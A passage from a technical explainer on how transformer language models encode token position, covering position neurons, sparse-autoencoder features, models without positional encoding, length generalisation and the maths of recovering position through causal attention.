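Whether a model develops oscillatory neurons may also depend on how long it trains. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model on OpenWebText. After 50,000 and 150,000 batches, it had strong position neurons of other kinds but no oscillatory ones, which had appeared by 300,000 batches. Larger models might also develop them with longer training. A model of the same size with no positional encoding had many strong position neurons but no oscillatory ones, so at least some position neurons don't need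 a position table.

The position neurons also seem to form two groups by depth. Their number rises and falls within roughly the first third of the layers, then rises and falls again in the rest, where the patterns are weaker. The first third is also where many OPT neurons detect single tokens or short phrases. Voita and colleagues therefore suggest that the model first uses position locally, to detect such phrases, and later uses it to handle longer stretches of text. They didn't test this by changing the neurons' activations.

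### How a neuron can turn a curve into ranges

A neuron can be active over a sharply defined range even if its input changes smoothly with position. On an ideal helix, the weighted sum that a neuron computes before the ReLU is a wave plus a steady slope, like a single column of the position table. Take an invented neuron in a model whose helix makes two turns over 1,024 positions, and let the sum at position $t$ be

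$$z_t=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(t-100)}{512}\right)-0.5-c\,\frac{t-100}{512}.$$

The cosine comes from the circular part of the helix, and −0.5 is the neuron's learned bias. The number $c$ sets how strongly the neuron responds to movement along the axis. The ReLU keeps positive values of $z_t$ and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Position | 100 | 228 | 356 | 484 | 612 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
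| Activation if $c=0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation if $c=0.6$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $c=0$, the neuron is active wherever the cosine is above 0.5, which is within 60 degrees, or 85 positions, of a peak. These ranges are positions 15 to 185 and 527 to 697. If $c=0.6$, the slope lowers the second peak below zero, so the neuron is active only from position 5 to 176. A neuron that responded only to the axis would switch on or off once.

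The token at each position also affects the sum. If it can raise or lower $z_t$ by up to 0.1, the neuron with $c=0$ is always active within 75 positions of a peak and never active more than 94 positions away. The token affects whether the neuron is active only in the 19 or so positions between. A larger contribution from the token would blur the pattern further, as in OPT's weak position neurons.

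Ten such neurons could cover all the positions if their peaks were about 51 positions apart and each had a bias of −0.95, making it active for a tenth of every turn. Together they would give a token's place within a turn to the nearest 51 positions or so, but couldn't distinguish positions a full turn apart. One more neuron, active only from position 512 onwards, would distinguish them. Voita and colleagues similarly propose that small OPT models can determine absolute position quite accurately by combining oscillatory neurons with others that mark wider ranges.

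The example shows that a helix can produce these patterns, but it doesn't show that OPT uses one. The 125-million-parameter OPT model has the ten neurons, yet the similarities between its position vectors have no periodic structure comparable to GPT-2's. However, each neuron responds to only one direction, and a wave along that direction could be strong enough to produce the neuron's pattern while contributing little to the overall similarity. In GPT-2, the edges of the ranges would be softer because its neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

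### Position features from a sparse autoencoder

Localised ranges also appear when researchers break GPT-2's input vectors into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few for each vector. In this SAE, each feature's activation passes through a ReLU, as it does for OPT's neurons.

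*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a research note from a 2024 training programme, examines an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the sums of token and position vectors that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small. The training covered only the first 128 positions, so the researchers could combine every vocabulary entry with each of these positions. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each position, then took the highest average as the feature's position score.

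Only about 50 features had substantial scores. Their activations varied little between tokens, and almost all the other features depended on the token alone. This fits with GPT-2's input tables, where position and token vectors are nearly separate.

Before the ReLU, the position features' activations were close to sine waves. Each rose above zero only once in the 128 positions, as the invented neuron does when its second peak is too low or lies beyond the end of the input. The first few positions had features of their own, sometimes several each, while later positions shared features with their neighbours. This is probably because the vectors for early positions are further apart. SAE training discourages many similar features, so positions with nearly parallel vectors tend to share one.

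The SAE had never trained on positions beyond 128. At those positions, its position features became active in the wrong places, and the vectors it rebuilt were worse than random vectors of similar length. If the features are waves cut off at zero, some would also become active again when the wave next rises above zero.

These features are part of the SAE, not GPT-2, so they don't show that GPT-2 itself divides positions into ranges. According to the research note, an accurate description of each feature leaves out how the features are arranged relative to one another. A list of 50 ranges could describe a smooth curve without showing that the ranges form a curve. The OPT neurons that mark ranges, by contrast, are part of the model, and later layers receive their outputs.

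### What do later layers use position neurons for?

Position neurons activate according to a token's position, not a pattern in the text. Voita and colleagues found that the output vectors of the strong ones don't seem to promote any meaningful set of next tokens. Position neurons therefore don't fit a common account of MLPs, in which a neuron detects a pattern in the text and raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. If they affect predictions, they probably do so through later layers.

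Position neurons may help the previous-token heads. In Yedidia's averaging experiments, one such head, L2H2, depended on a precise position signal from the first two layers. Neurons or attention in those layers could contribute to that signal, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

The evidence is better that the strong attention later heads give to the first token depends on how the first MLP transforms the position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared the first MLP's response to a position vector alone with the change the same vector makes to the MLP's output when a token is present. The two had a median cosine similarity above 0.82 at every position, and above 0.99 at the first. The calculation leaves out attention and LayerNorm, but it suggests that the MLP's response to position depends only moderately on the token.

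At the first position, this response produces extremely large values in three of the residual stream's 768 entries. The later heads have a learned query bias that gives high scores to keys with these values. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the key weights for those three entries to zero, average attention to the first token fell from 56% to 37%. Doing the same for three random entries had no effect. The experiment doesn't identify which neurons are responsible, and they may not be the ones Gurnee and colleagues plotted.

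Neither they nor Voita and colleagues intervened on position neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues used a method that would suit position neurons on a different kind of neuron. They removed the output of one layer-4 neuron from the input to a single head in layer 5 and left the model's other inputs unchanged. The head then attended less to the start token, and its output became larger. Removing the output of position neurons from L2H2's input in the same way would show whether that head needs them to find the previous token.

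*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find about 20 features for image rows and columns in a vision transformer that adds position vectors at its input. Setting these features to zero removed spatial structure from every later layer. Moving them between parts of the image reduced classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points.

The image experiments also illustrate the difference between information a probe can find and information a model uses. When the researchers zeroed the features but restored the part of each vector that the SAE had failed to rebuild, a probe could again identify the exact position in 57% to 93% of cases, but the model's classification accuracy was still 16 to 22 points below normal.

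A similar test in GPT-2 would need to change the position neurons as a group, because neurons with overlapping ranges could make up for the loss of any single one. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over all positions would remove the position information without shutting the neuron off. Researchers could compare the resulting damage with the damage from doing the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers with outputs of similar size. They could also give the position neurons at position 100 the activations they normally have at position 600, and check whether later heads shift their attention accordingly.

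If the predictions hardly changed, the neurons might still matter, because the residual stream also contains the original position vectors. Researchers could then subtract those vectors after the first few layers and repeat the test. If changing the neurons now worsened the predictions much more, the neurons and the vectors would be partly interchangeable sources of position for the later layers.

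## Do models trained without positional encoding learn position?

A model trained without positional encoding (NoPE) can predict text almost as well as a model trained with it. Researchers can also recover a token's approximate position from the model's internal vectors. NoPE models often work on inputs somewhat longer than those they were trained on, and several recent models omit positional encoding from some layers to handle long inputs better.

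### An early sign in speech recognition

The first evidence came from language models for speech recognition. Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, trained transformers with 12, 24 and 42 layers on text from the LibriSpeech dataset, with sinusoidal positional encoding and with no positional encoding. Removing the encoding lowered perplexity on test text from 66.1 to 63.4 with 12 layers, from 60.8 to 59.2 with 24, and from 57.7 to 56.8 with 42. Perplexity on the training text also fell, so reduced overfitting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

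This comparison covers only the sinusoidal encoding and gives a single result for each model. The sentences also averaged only 21 words, and the models had no access to earlier sentences, so they rarely had to track more than a few dozen positions.

The attention patterns of the 24-layer models are a more direct sign that NoPE models recover order. In the model without an encoding, the first layer attended mostly to the current word, and the next two averaged roughly evenly over the sentence so far. Layers 4 to 9 attended to small windows of neighbouring words, much as they did in the model with an encoding. A layer can't reliably pick out neighbouring words unless earlier layers have supplied some information about order.

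In *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, Irie (2025) recounts that speech researchers soon used the finding, but that many later papers credit it to work from 2022 and 2023.

### Predictions with and without an encoding

In 2022, Haviv and colleagues made a broader comparison, training models of four sizes on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The smallest model has the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as GPT-2 small. The table gives each model's perplexity on text held back from training.

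| Parameters | No encoding | Learned table | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

Training without a learned position table like GPT-2's raises perplexity by only 0.5% in the smallest model and 0.4% in the largest. The difference is larger when compared with ALiBi. Without any encoding, perplexity is 11% higher than with ALiBi at 125 million parameters and 5% higher at 1.3 billion. So a causal model doesn't need an explicit encoding to predict text well, but a good encoding still helps, especially in small models.

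The NoPE models did slightly worse than those with a learned table, and the gap is probably not just noise. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the NoPE model had a perplexity of 20.97, compared with 20.42 for the learned table. That difference alone could be noise, since Haviv and colleagues note that in earlier work on the same dataset, five runs of one model from different random starts differed by up to 0.9. But the learned table did better in all eight settings they tried, across different datasets, model sizes and input lengths. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times.

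The gap may also grow with input length. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it was 0.04 or 0.05 for inputs of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, but 0.15 for inputs of 2,048. The gap to ALiBi grew more clearly, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

These models were trained on about 2.6 billion tokens (10,000 batches of 256,000), which is little for their size, so longer training might have changed how much an encoding mattered. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and compared it with a RoPE model trained in the same way. The two were still nearly tied after this much longer training. Perplexity on books was 14.6 without an encoding and 14.5 with RoPE, and the average score on seven tests of commonsense reasoning was 46.2% without an encoding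 and 46.1% with RoPE.

Haviv and colleagues' control experiment rules out another possible explanation, that word order hardly matters for predicting text. Their unmasked models, which fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147.18 without a positional encoding and about 4 with one. The unmasked NoPE model makes the same predictions for every gap in a text, because each gap contains the same marker and identical tokens get identical outputs without position information.

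The control also supports the idea that NoPE models work because of the causal mask. The two kinds of model have different training tasks and input lengths, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. But an unmasked transformer without an encoding provably can't distinguish word orders, so no amount of training could have closed the gap completely.

### Position in the internal vectors

Haviv and colleagues tested directly whether NoPE models represent position, since good predictions don't show that they do. They used their position probe on every layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. As a baseline for the probe's error, always guessing the middle of the 1,024-token input would be off by about 256 positions on average.

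The probe did no better than a random baseline on the output of the NoPE model's first layer. Within four layers, it estimated position more accurately than it did on the ALiBi model. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as on the model with a learned table, which receives every token's exact position at the input. In the final layers, all the models lost much of their information about position.

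The probe's failure at the first layer makes it less likely that it had merely memorised which tokens tend to occur early in the training texts. The first layer's output still contains plenty of information about the token itself, so memorisation should have given the probe some success there. Longer patterns, such as the way articles typically open, could still have helped it in later layers.

The position estimates were most accurate near the start of the input and became less accurate further on, so a NoPE model may distinguish position 5 from position 10 much better than position 505 from position 510. But its token predictions didn't get noticeably worse towards the end. Haviv and colleagues divided inputs into eight segments, and in every segment the NoPE model did about as well as the model with a learned table, or slightly worse.

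Voita and colleagues found position neurons in a NoPE model with 125 million parameters. This is further evidence that models trained without positional encoding learn position, and it doesn't depend on a probe. Neither this result nor the probing result shows whether the model's predictions depend on positional information.

### Does the model use absolute position, or only word order?

Haviv and colleagues tried to answer this by shuffling all the tokens before a randomly chosen token in each of 100 inputs to their WikiText-103 model. This raised the average loss on the chosen token from about 4 to about 11. These figures are probably in bits, since the model's overall perplexity of 20.97 corresponds to a loss of 4.4 bits per token. If so, shuffling raised the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of about 16 equally likely words to about 2,000.

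Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model uses the position information it has acquired, but a dependence on relative order alone could explain the result. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it, such as "York" after "New", does not use absolute position. Shuffling 300 earlier tokens would still make its predictions much worse, because the original last token would stay in place in only about one in 300 shuffles.

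Irie explains that any causal transformer with two or more layers can tell different word orders apart. It can do this without representing any token's index, so sensitivity to order is weak evidence that a model uses absolute position.

The probe recovered absolute position less accurately from the ALiBi model than from the NoPE model, yet the ALiBi model made better predictions. This suggests that absolute position isn't what matters most for prediction. ALiBi's built-in bias toward nearby tokens may be more useful than distinguishing position 600 from position 700.

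A better test, which Haviv and colleagues didn't try, would change the NoPE model's estimate of absolute position while leaving the text alone. Researchers could find the directions in the residual stream that the probe relies on, replace the activations along them at position 100 with typical values from position 600, and measure the effect on predictions. If the predictions barely changed, the model would mostly be using relative order or some other source of position.

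### Inputs longer than those in training

A learned table has no rows for positions beyond its length, and RoPE produces unfamiliar rotations at distances that never occurred in training. A NoPE model has neither problem, so it might be better at length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) tested models without positional encoding on ten small tasks in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. Eight were copying, reversing, addition, sorting, summation, parity, evaluating polynomials and following chains of variable assignments. The other two were standard tests of translating commands into actions and editing strings. For each task, they trained models from scratch with about 107 million parameters and the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as GPT-2 small. In most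 tasks, the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples up to 40, counted in digits, words or other units depending on the task.

"The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers" compared models with no positional encoding (NoPE) to models using the sinusoidal encoding, ALiBi, RoPE or the T5 model's relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on the distance between the tokens. Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On longer examples, NoPE had the best average rank across the ten tasks, followed by T5's bias. ALiBi came in the middle, while RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly.

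Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and each model was trained on only one task. But other small experiments had similar results. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that removing the encoding improved generalisation on parity and on matching brackets. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports the same for transformers that learn a linear relationship from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy at the trained lengths barely fell.

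The advantage is much more limited in language models. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on code, using inputs of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity on up to 200 tokens at the end of each file, varying how much of the preceding code they gave the models. These are the results for files of 3,750 to 4,000 tokens.

| Tokens of context | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
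|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| 1,200 | 2.44 | 2.54 | 2.98 |
| 1,400 | 2.43 | 2.64 | 147 |
| 1,600 | 3.45 | 4.05 | 508 |
| 1,800 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 672 |
| 2,560 | 439 | 138 | 874 |

The NoPE model predicted slightly better with 1,400 tokens than with 1,024, whereas the RoPE model had already failed by 1,400. For every group of files long enough to test, NoPE's perplexity at 1,800 tokens was above 25, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that NoPE generalises to contexts of up to 1,800 tokens. It would be fairer to say that NoPE handles inputs about 40% longer than those in training.

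Wang and colleagues trained a model without positional encoding (NoPE) on sequences of 2,048 tokens. It could handle sequences about 20% longer before its predictions got much worse, compared with 10% for a model with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). At 4,096 tokens both models failed, with perplexities on books of 327 for NoPE and 491 for RoPE. At 8,192 tokens NoPE did worse than RoPE.

The failure coincided with attention spreading too thinly. Suppose one useful token has a score 8 higher than each of the others. With 2,048 tokens it gets 59% of the attention, but with 8,192 it gets only 27%, because the many small weights add up. Multiplying all the scores by 1.2 would raise its share to 64%. When Wang and colleagues made this change to their NoPE model, without further training, its perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from 327 to 16.0. The same change didn't fix the RoPE model.

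This supports the view that spreading attention causes much of the failure, but it doesn't make NoPE the best choice for long inputs. Even with a separate factor for each of its 704 heads, fitted on texts of 8,192 tokens, the NoPE model had a perplexity of 21.1 at that length. The RoPE model achieved 15.0 with no extra training when used with YaRN, a method of adjusting RoPE for longer inputs.

### Recent models that leave out some encodings

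Developers have mostly adopted a compromise, omitting positional encoding from some layers and keeping it in the others. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues proposed such a design in *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025), and say it outperforms ordinary RoPE models on both long and short tasks. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), the idea is that NoPE layers are better at retrieving information from anywhere in the input, while RoPE layers are better at modelling nearby text because they favour recent tokens.

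| Model | Layers without positional encoding | Stated reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Some attention layers, between layers with RoPE | Generalising to longer inputs |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Every fourth layer | Better long-context performance without harming short tasks |
| Jamba (AI21 Labs) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Full-attention layers, alongside layers of another kind | Full attention works without RoPE, which also helps with longer inputs |

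Meta calls its design iRoPE. According to the announcement, quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), the "i" stands for "interleaved" and also hints at the long-term goal of "infinite" context. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes how Scout also rescales its attention scores when processing inputs, a remedy similar to Wang and colleagues'. Meta says Scout supports inputs of up to 10 million tokens, but that doesn't show how well the model uses inputs that long.

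Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* cites Yang and colleagues' work as the source of its design, which removes RoPE from a quarter of the layers. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. It still uses YaRN to reach 128,000, so removing RoPE from those layers wasn't enough by itself.

The entries for Jamba and Kimi K3 come from Liu, He and Qiu (2026), *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*. Both models combine full attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The summary layers process tokens in order, so they can supply position information even though the attention layers have no positional encoding.

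### What newer tests show about mixing encodings

Liu and colleagues trained models that combined RoPE and NoPE, with 376 million to 1 billion parameters, on inputs of 4,096 tokens. These models had lower perplexity than RoPE-only models even at the trained length, and did better on longer inputs. To extend the models further, they restricted the RoPE attention to the nearest 4,096 tokens and applied the NoPE attention to the whole input. They also multiplied the NoPE scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, reaching 1.25 at 32,768 tokens.

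Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of RoPE to NoPE heads within each layer. Three RoPE heads for every NoPE head worked best in most cases, both at the trained length and beyond it. A higher share of NoPE heads made the models worse at handling longer inputs.

Liu and colleagues hid a piece of information in a long prompt and looked at where each head attended when the model had to retrieve it. Heads without positional encoding (NoPE) were more likely than heads with rotary encoding (RoPE) to have the right place among their 64 most attended tokens, but they spread their attention more widely. In models with equal numbers of each, adding random noise to the RoPE heads damaged performance more than adding it to the NoPE heads. Liu and colleagues conclude that NoPE heads roughly locate distant information and RoPE heads reduce the noise. They also consider NoPE unreliable on its own, although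 the proportions they compared didn't include a model with only NoPE heads.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) tests NoPE alone on synthetic tasks designed to measure abilities such as multi-step reasoning, and reports accuracy close to zero. NoPE caught up with RoPE once the researchers added Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. This suggests that NoPE models did poorly on those tasks mainly because they had trouble finding nearby tokens, and that RoPE isn't the only way to fix this.

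Differences between the tasks may explain why this result was poor while Kazemnejad and colleagues reported near-perfect scores at trained lengths. A NoPE model has to learn to recover token order as well as solve the task, and some tasks may require order to be recovered more precisely than the model manages in training. Average perplexity on ordinary text can hide this imprecision, since many words can be predicted without the exact positions of earlier ones.

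The success of mixed models is also limited evidence about what NoPE models learn. In a mixed model, a layer with RoPE can attend to the previous token and write the result into the residual stream, where a later NoPE layer can read it. The NoPE layer then doesn't need to work out token order from the causal mask. The best evidence that the mask is enough for a model to learn position still comes from models with no positional encoding in any layer.

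## How can causal attention reveal a token's position?

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend to one token, the second to two and the hundredth to a hundred. The main explanations of how NoPE models recover position all depend on this growing number. They start from a head that attends equally to every visible token, so its output is the average of those tokens' value vectors. Let $t$ be the number of visible tokens, including the current one, so the start token at position 0 has $t=1$. As $t$ grows, the start token's share of the average falls, the average vector gets shorter, and its direction changes less from one position to the next. Each of these changes could give later layers information about position.

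### Counting from the start token

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a NoPE model's first layer can compute absolute position if every input begins with a start token. The proof chooses weights for one head and uses three entries of the residual stream:

1. The first entry is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0.
2. The head's keys depend only on the first entry, so they are all the same. Whatever the query is, every visible token gets the same score and therefore a weight of $1/t$.
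3. The head's values depend only on the second entry, so the start token has the value 1 and the others have 0. Their average is $1/t$, and the head writes this to the third entry.
4. The MLP converts $1/t$ into $t$.

At the fourth token, for instance, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the head outputs ¼. The last step uses the general result that a wide enough MLP can approximate any continuous function. LayerNorm rescales the vector before the MLP, but the proof cites a known method for handling this. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

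Yin, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *StableMask* that this works because the start token breaks the symmetry between positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues consider the requirement mild, since prompts usually begin with instructions that could play the same role. But an ordinary word is a less reliable marker, because if the first word of a text occurs again, it has the value 1 both times and the head outputs $2/t$.

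The signal also loses precision quickly. Neighbouring tokens get values that differ by

$$\frac1t-\frac1{t+1}=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},$$

which is 0.009 at $t=10$, about 0.0001 at $t=100$ and about 0.000001 at $t=1{,}000$. If other parts of the model disturb the third entry by 0.0001, the estimate of $t$ is off by about one token at 100 and by about 100 tokens at 1,000. Rounding has a similar effect. In bfloat16, a common number format for training that keeps only two or three significant digits, some neighbouring values of $1/t$ become equal soon after $t=180$.

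A head can regain some precision by scoring the start token higher than the rest. If this multiplies the start token's exponentiated score by $S$, its attention weight at position $t$ is $S/(S+t-1)$. Raising the score by only 6.9 gives $S \approx 1{,}000$. At $t=1{,}000$, the weight then changes by about 0.00025 from one token to the next, about 250 times as much as when all tokens score equally.

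A higher score doesn't improve the estimate of $t$ if the head's attention to the other tokens is uneven. If their average exponentiated score varies by 5% from text to text, the estimate also varies by about 5%, which is 5 tokens at position 100 and 50 tokens at position 1,000. A model that counts this way should estimate early positions much more precisely than late ones, as the results of Haviv and colleagues' probe suggested.

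A second theorem by Kazemnejad and colleagues shows that once the residual stream contains $t$, attention scores in later layers can be the sum of a part that depends on content and a part that depends only on distance. For example, the query at the $t$th token can include the pair $(-t,1)$ and the key at the $i$th token the pair $(1,i)$. Their dot product adds $i-t$ to the score, which favours recent tokens as ALiBi does. To make the score peak exactly one token back, the model would need to represent position with more than one number. Its first MLP could map $t$ to a point on a curve, for example by using sines and cosines, but the result would be only as accurate as the value of $t$ in the residual stream.

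### The average gets shorter

The length of the averaged vector can carry position information without a start token, which the counting method needs. When a head averages many independent vectors, their entries partly cancel, so the average tends to be shorter at later positions, where the head averages more vectors. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that this gives even an untrained model some information about position.

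One experiment used an untrained, randomly initialised 12-layer NoPE model with the same width as GPT-2 small. Its input was sequences of 512 random vectors instead of text, so a probe on the model's output had no words to memorise. The probe still estimated position much better than always guessing the middle, which is off by 128 positions on average, and its estimates improved as the model was given more layers.

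The derivation needs two facts about an untrained model. First, its attention is nearly even. With weights of standard deviation $\sigma=0.02$, the scores have a variance of only 0.0079, so a typical token's weight is within about 9% of the average. Second, the value vectors of different tokens are independent. Let $d$ be the width of the model. After LayerNorm, each entry of a token's vector has variance 1, and each entry of its value vector is a sum of $d$ products, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The value entry $v_i$ of token $i$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $d\sigma^2$, and the average over $t$ tokens has variance

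$$\frac1{t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathrm{E}[v_iv_j]=\frac{1}{t^2}\cdot t\cdot d\sigma^2=\frac{d\sigma^2}{t}.$$

Independence makes all $t^2$ terms in the double sum zero except the $t$ terms with $i=j$. The head's output matrix then multiplies the variance by another $d\sigma^2$, which gives $d^2\sigma^4/t$, or about $0.094/t$ in this model. In an unmasked model, every token averages over the whole input, so the variance is the same everywhere and gives no information about position.

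LayerNorm would erase this signal if the residual stream contained only the attention output. But the model adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose entries have a variance of $\sigma^2=0.0004$ at every position.

| Tokens in the average | Variance of the attention output | Its share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.00094 | 70% |
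| 512 | 0.00018 | 32% |

LayerNorm makes the total variance equal at every position but doesn't change the shares in the last column. A later layer could therefore estimate position by comparing the two parts, if it can separate them.

Chi and colleagues' own argument concerns single entries of the vector. The weight matrices amplify some entries slightly more than others, so the variance of one entry still depends on $t$ after LayerNorm. The effect is faint in an untrained model of this size, where an entry's amplification typically differs from the average by about 7%. For an entry 7% above average, the variance falls from 1.07 at the first token to 1.05 at the hundredth and 1.02 at the last. A layer also can't measure this variance directly, because it is taken over many inputs and the layer has only one vector at each position. It would have to combine evidence from many entries. Training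 could make the signal clearer by making attention outputs point in different directions from the token vectors.

To check whether the pattern persists after training, Chi and colleagues trained a 162-million-parameter NoPE model on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly even on average, and the variance fell with position much as predicted. Higher layers deviated from the predicted pattern. Chi and colleagues suggest that those layers rely more on meaning than on position, but didn't alter the variance to see whether the model's predictions depended on it.

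The derivation also assumes that all the tokens are different, while real text repeats words. Suppose different words have perpendicular value vectors of length 1, and a head averages words drawn independently according to their frequencies $p_w$. The expected squared length of the average is

$$\sum_w p_w^2+\frac{1-\sum_w p_w^2}{t}.$$

If the sum of the squared frequencies is 0.01, the squared length is 0.020 at 100 tokens and 0.011 at 1,000. Without repetition, it would be 0.010 and 0.001. Common words keep the squared length from falling below 0.01, so the length of the average changes very little beyond a few hundred tokens.

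### Nearby averages point in similar directions

The averages at two nearby positions contain mostly the same tokens, so they should point in similar directions. Zuo and colleagues propose that NoPE models could use these similarities to recover position.

To see how large the effect is, let the value vectors $e_1,e_2,\dots$ be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. Let $a_m$ be the average of the first $m$ vectors and $a_n$ the average of the first $n$, with $m\le n$. The two averages share $m$ vectors, so

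$$a_m\cdot a_n=\frac{m}{mn}=\frac1n,\qquad |a_m|=\frac{1}{\sqrt m},\qquad |a_n|=\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{mn}}=\sqrt{\frac mn}.$$

| Tokens in the two averages | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.953 | 17.5° |
| 10 and 20 | 0.707 | 45° |
| 100 and 101 | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| 100 and 200 | 0.707 | 45° |

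This is the random-walk formula again, since dividing a running sum by $t$ doesn't change its direction. The similarity depends only on the ratio of the two positions, so it is the same for the 10th and 20th tokens as for the 100th and 200th. But the average at the first token is that token's value, and its similarity to the average at token $n$ is $1/\sqrt n$, so comparing the two would give absolute position.

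This signal fades more slowly than the count. From 10 to 1,000 tokens, the difference between neighbouring values of $1/t$ shrinks about 9,000-fold, but the angle between neighbouring averages shrinks only about tenfold.

LayerNorm makes the similarities easier to use. The dot product $a_m\cdot a_n$ is $1/n$ for every earlier token, so without rescaling, a head that compared these averages directly would give all earlier tokens the same score. LayerNorm gives the averages equal lengths, which makes the score proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, so it rises towards the current token. At the hundredth token, the head would have to multiply the similarity by about 200 to give each token $e$ times the weight of the one before it. If the head also gave the current token a lower score, as GPT-2's early previous-token heads do, it could pick out the previous token. In a real model, the tokens' own vectors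 would add noise to these scores.

Zuo and colleagues derive only that nearer averages tend to be more similar, not the exact formula. In their simulations with random attention weights, this was reliable only when the weights varied little. They then measured similarities in 6-layer models with 10.6 million parameters, which they trained on four tasks that require knowledge of order:

- adding two numbers of up to three digits
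- reversing a number of up to 16 digits
- finding where a digit first occurs in a number
- working out how the digits of a number have been rearranged

Their adjacency score compares two tokens at a time with a reference token. It is the share of comparisons in which the token nearer the reference also has the vector more similar to the reference's. For example, suppose the reference is the fourth token, and its similarities to the first four tokens, itself included, are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 1. The nearer token is more similar in five of the six possible comparisons, so the score is 0.83. Random vectors score about 0.5.

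In untrained models, the score rose from about 0.5 for the token vectors to between 0.97 and 0.99 after the first layer. Models with an unmasked attention step did not show this pattern. The pattern also disappeared when Zuo and colleagues made the initial weights ten times larger than usual, probably because attention was then no longer spread almost evenly.

They calculated a similar score for how well the variance of each vector's entries put the tokens in order. These are the scores after training.

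| Task | Similarity, layer 1 | Similarity, layer 2 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 1 | Variance, layer 2 | Variance, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Finding a digit | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Rearrangement | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance alone isn't enough to explain how these models determine position. This is reasonable for the later layers, where sorting tokens by variance often gives a nearly random order. But in the first layer, variance has the higher score in three of the four tasks. A model could use variance there and store the resulting position estimate in another form, after which it would no longer need the variance.

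Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict a token's position in 32-token inputs from the token's full vector, the vector's variance, or the vector's cosine similarity to the last token's vector. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer. But the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from using the last token's vector, so this test shows what the last token could learn about earlier tokens' positions, not that each token has access to its own.

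In untrained models, the full vectors gave the worst predictions, but Chi and colleagues' probe succeeded under different conditions. They trained it on 5,000 batches of new random vectors, while Zuo and colleagues trained theirs on only 1,600 samples and tested it on unfamiliar digits. A probe needs varied examples to learn a signal whose direction changes with the text.

### When every token is the same

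None of these signals exists if the input is a single token repeated, with no start token. There is no start token's share to measure, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector at every position, so neither its length nor its direction varies. No NoPE model can recover position from such an input, whatever its weights or number of layers.

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that every position has the same vector at the start of a layer. LayerNorm gives the same result $u$ at every position, so every value vector is $uW_V$. If a head at the $t$th token gives the visible tokens the weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_t$, its output is

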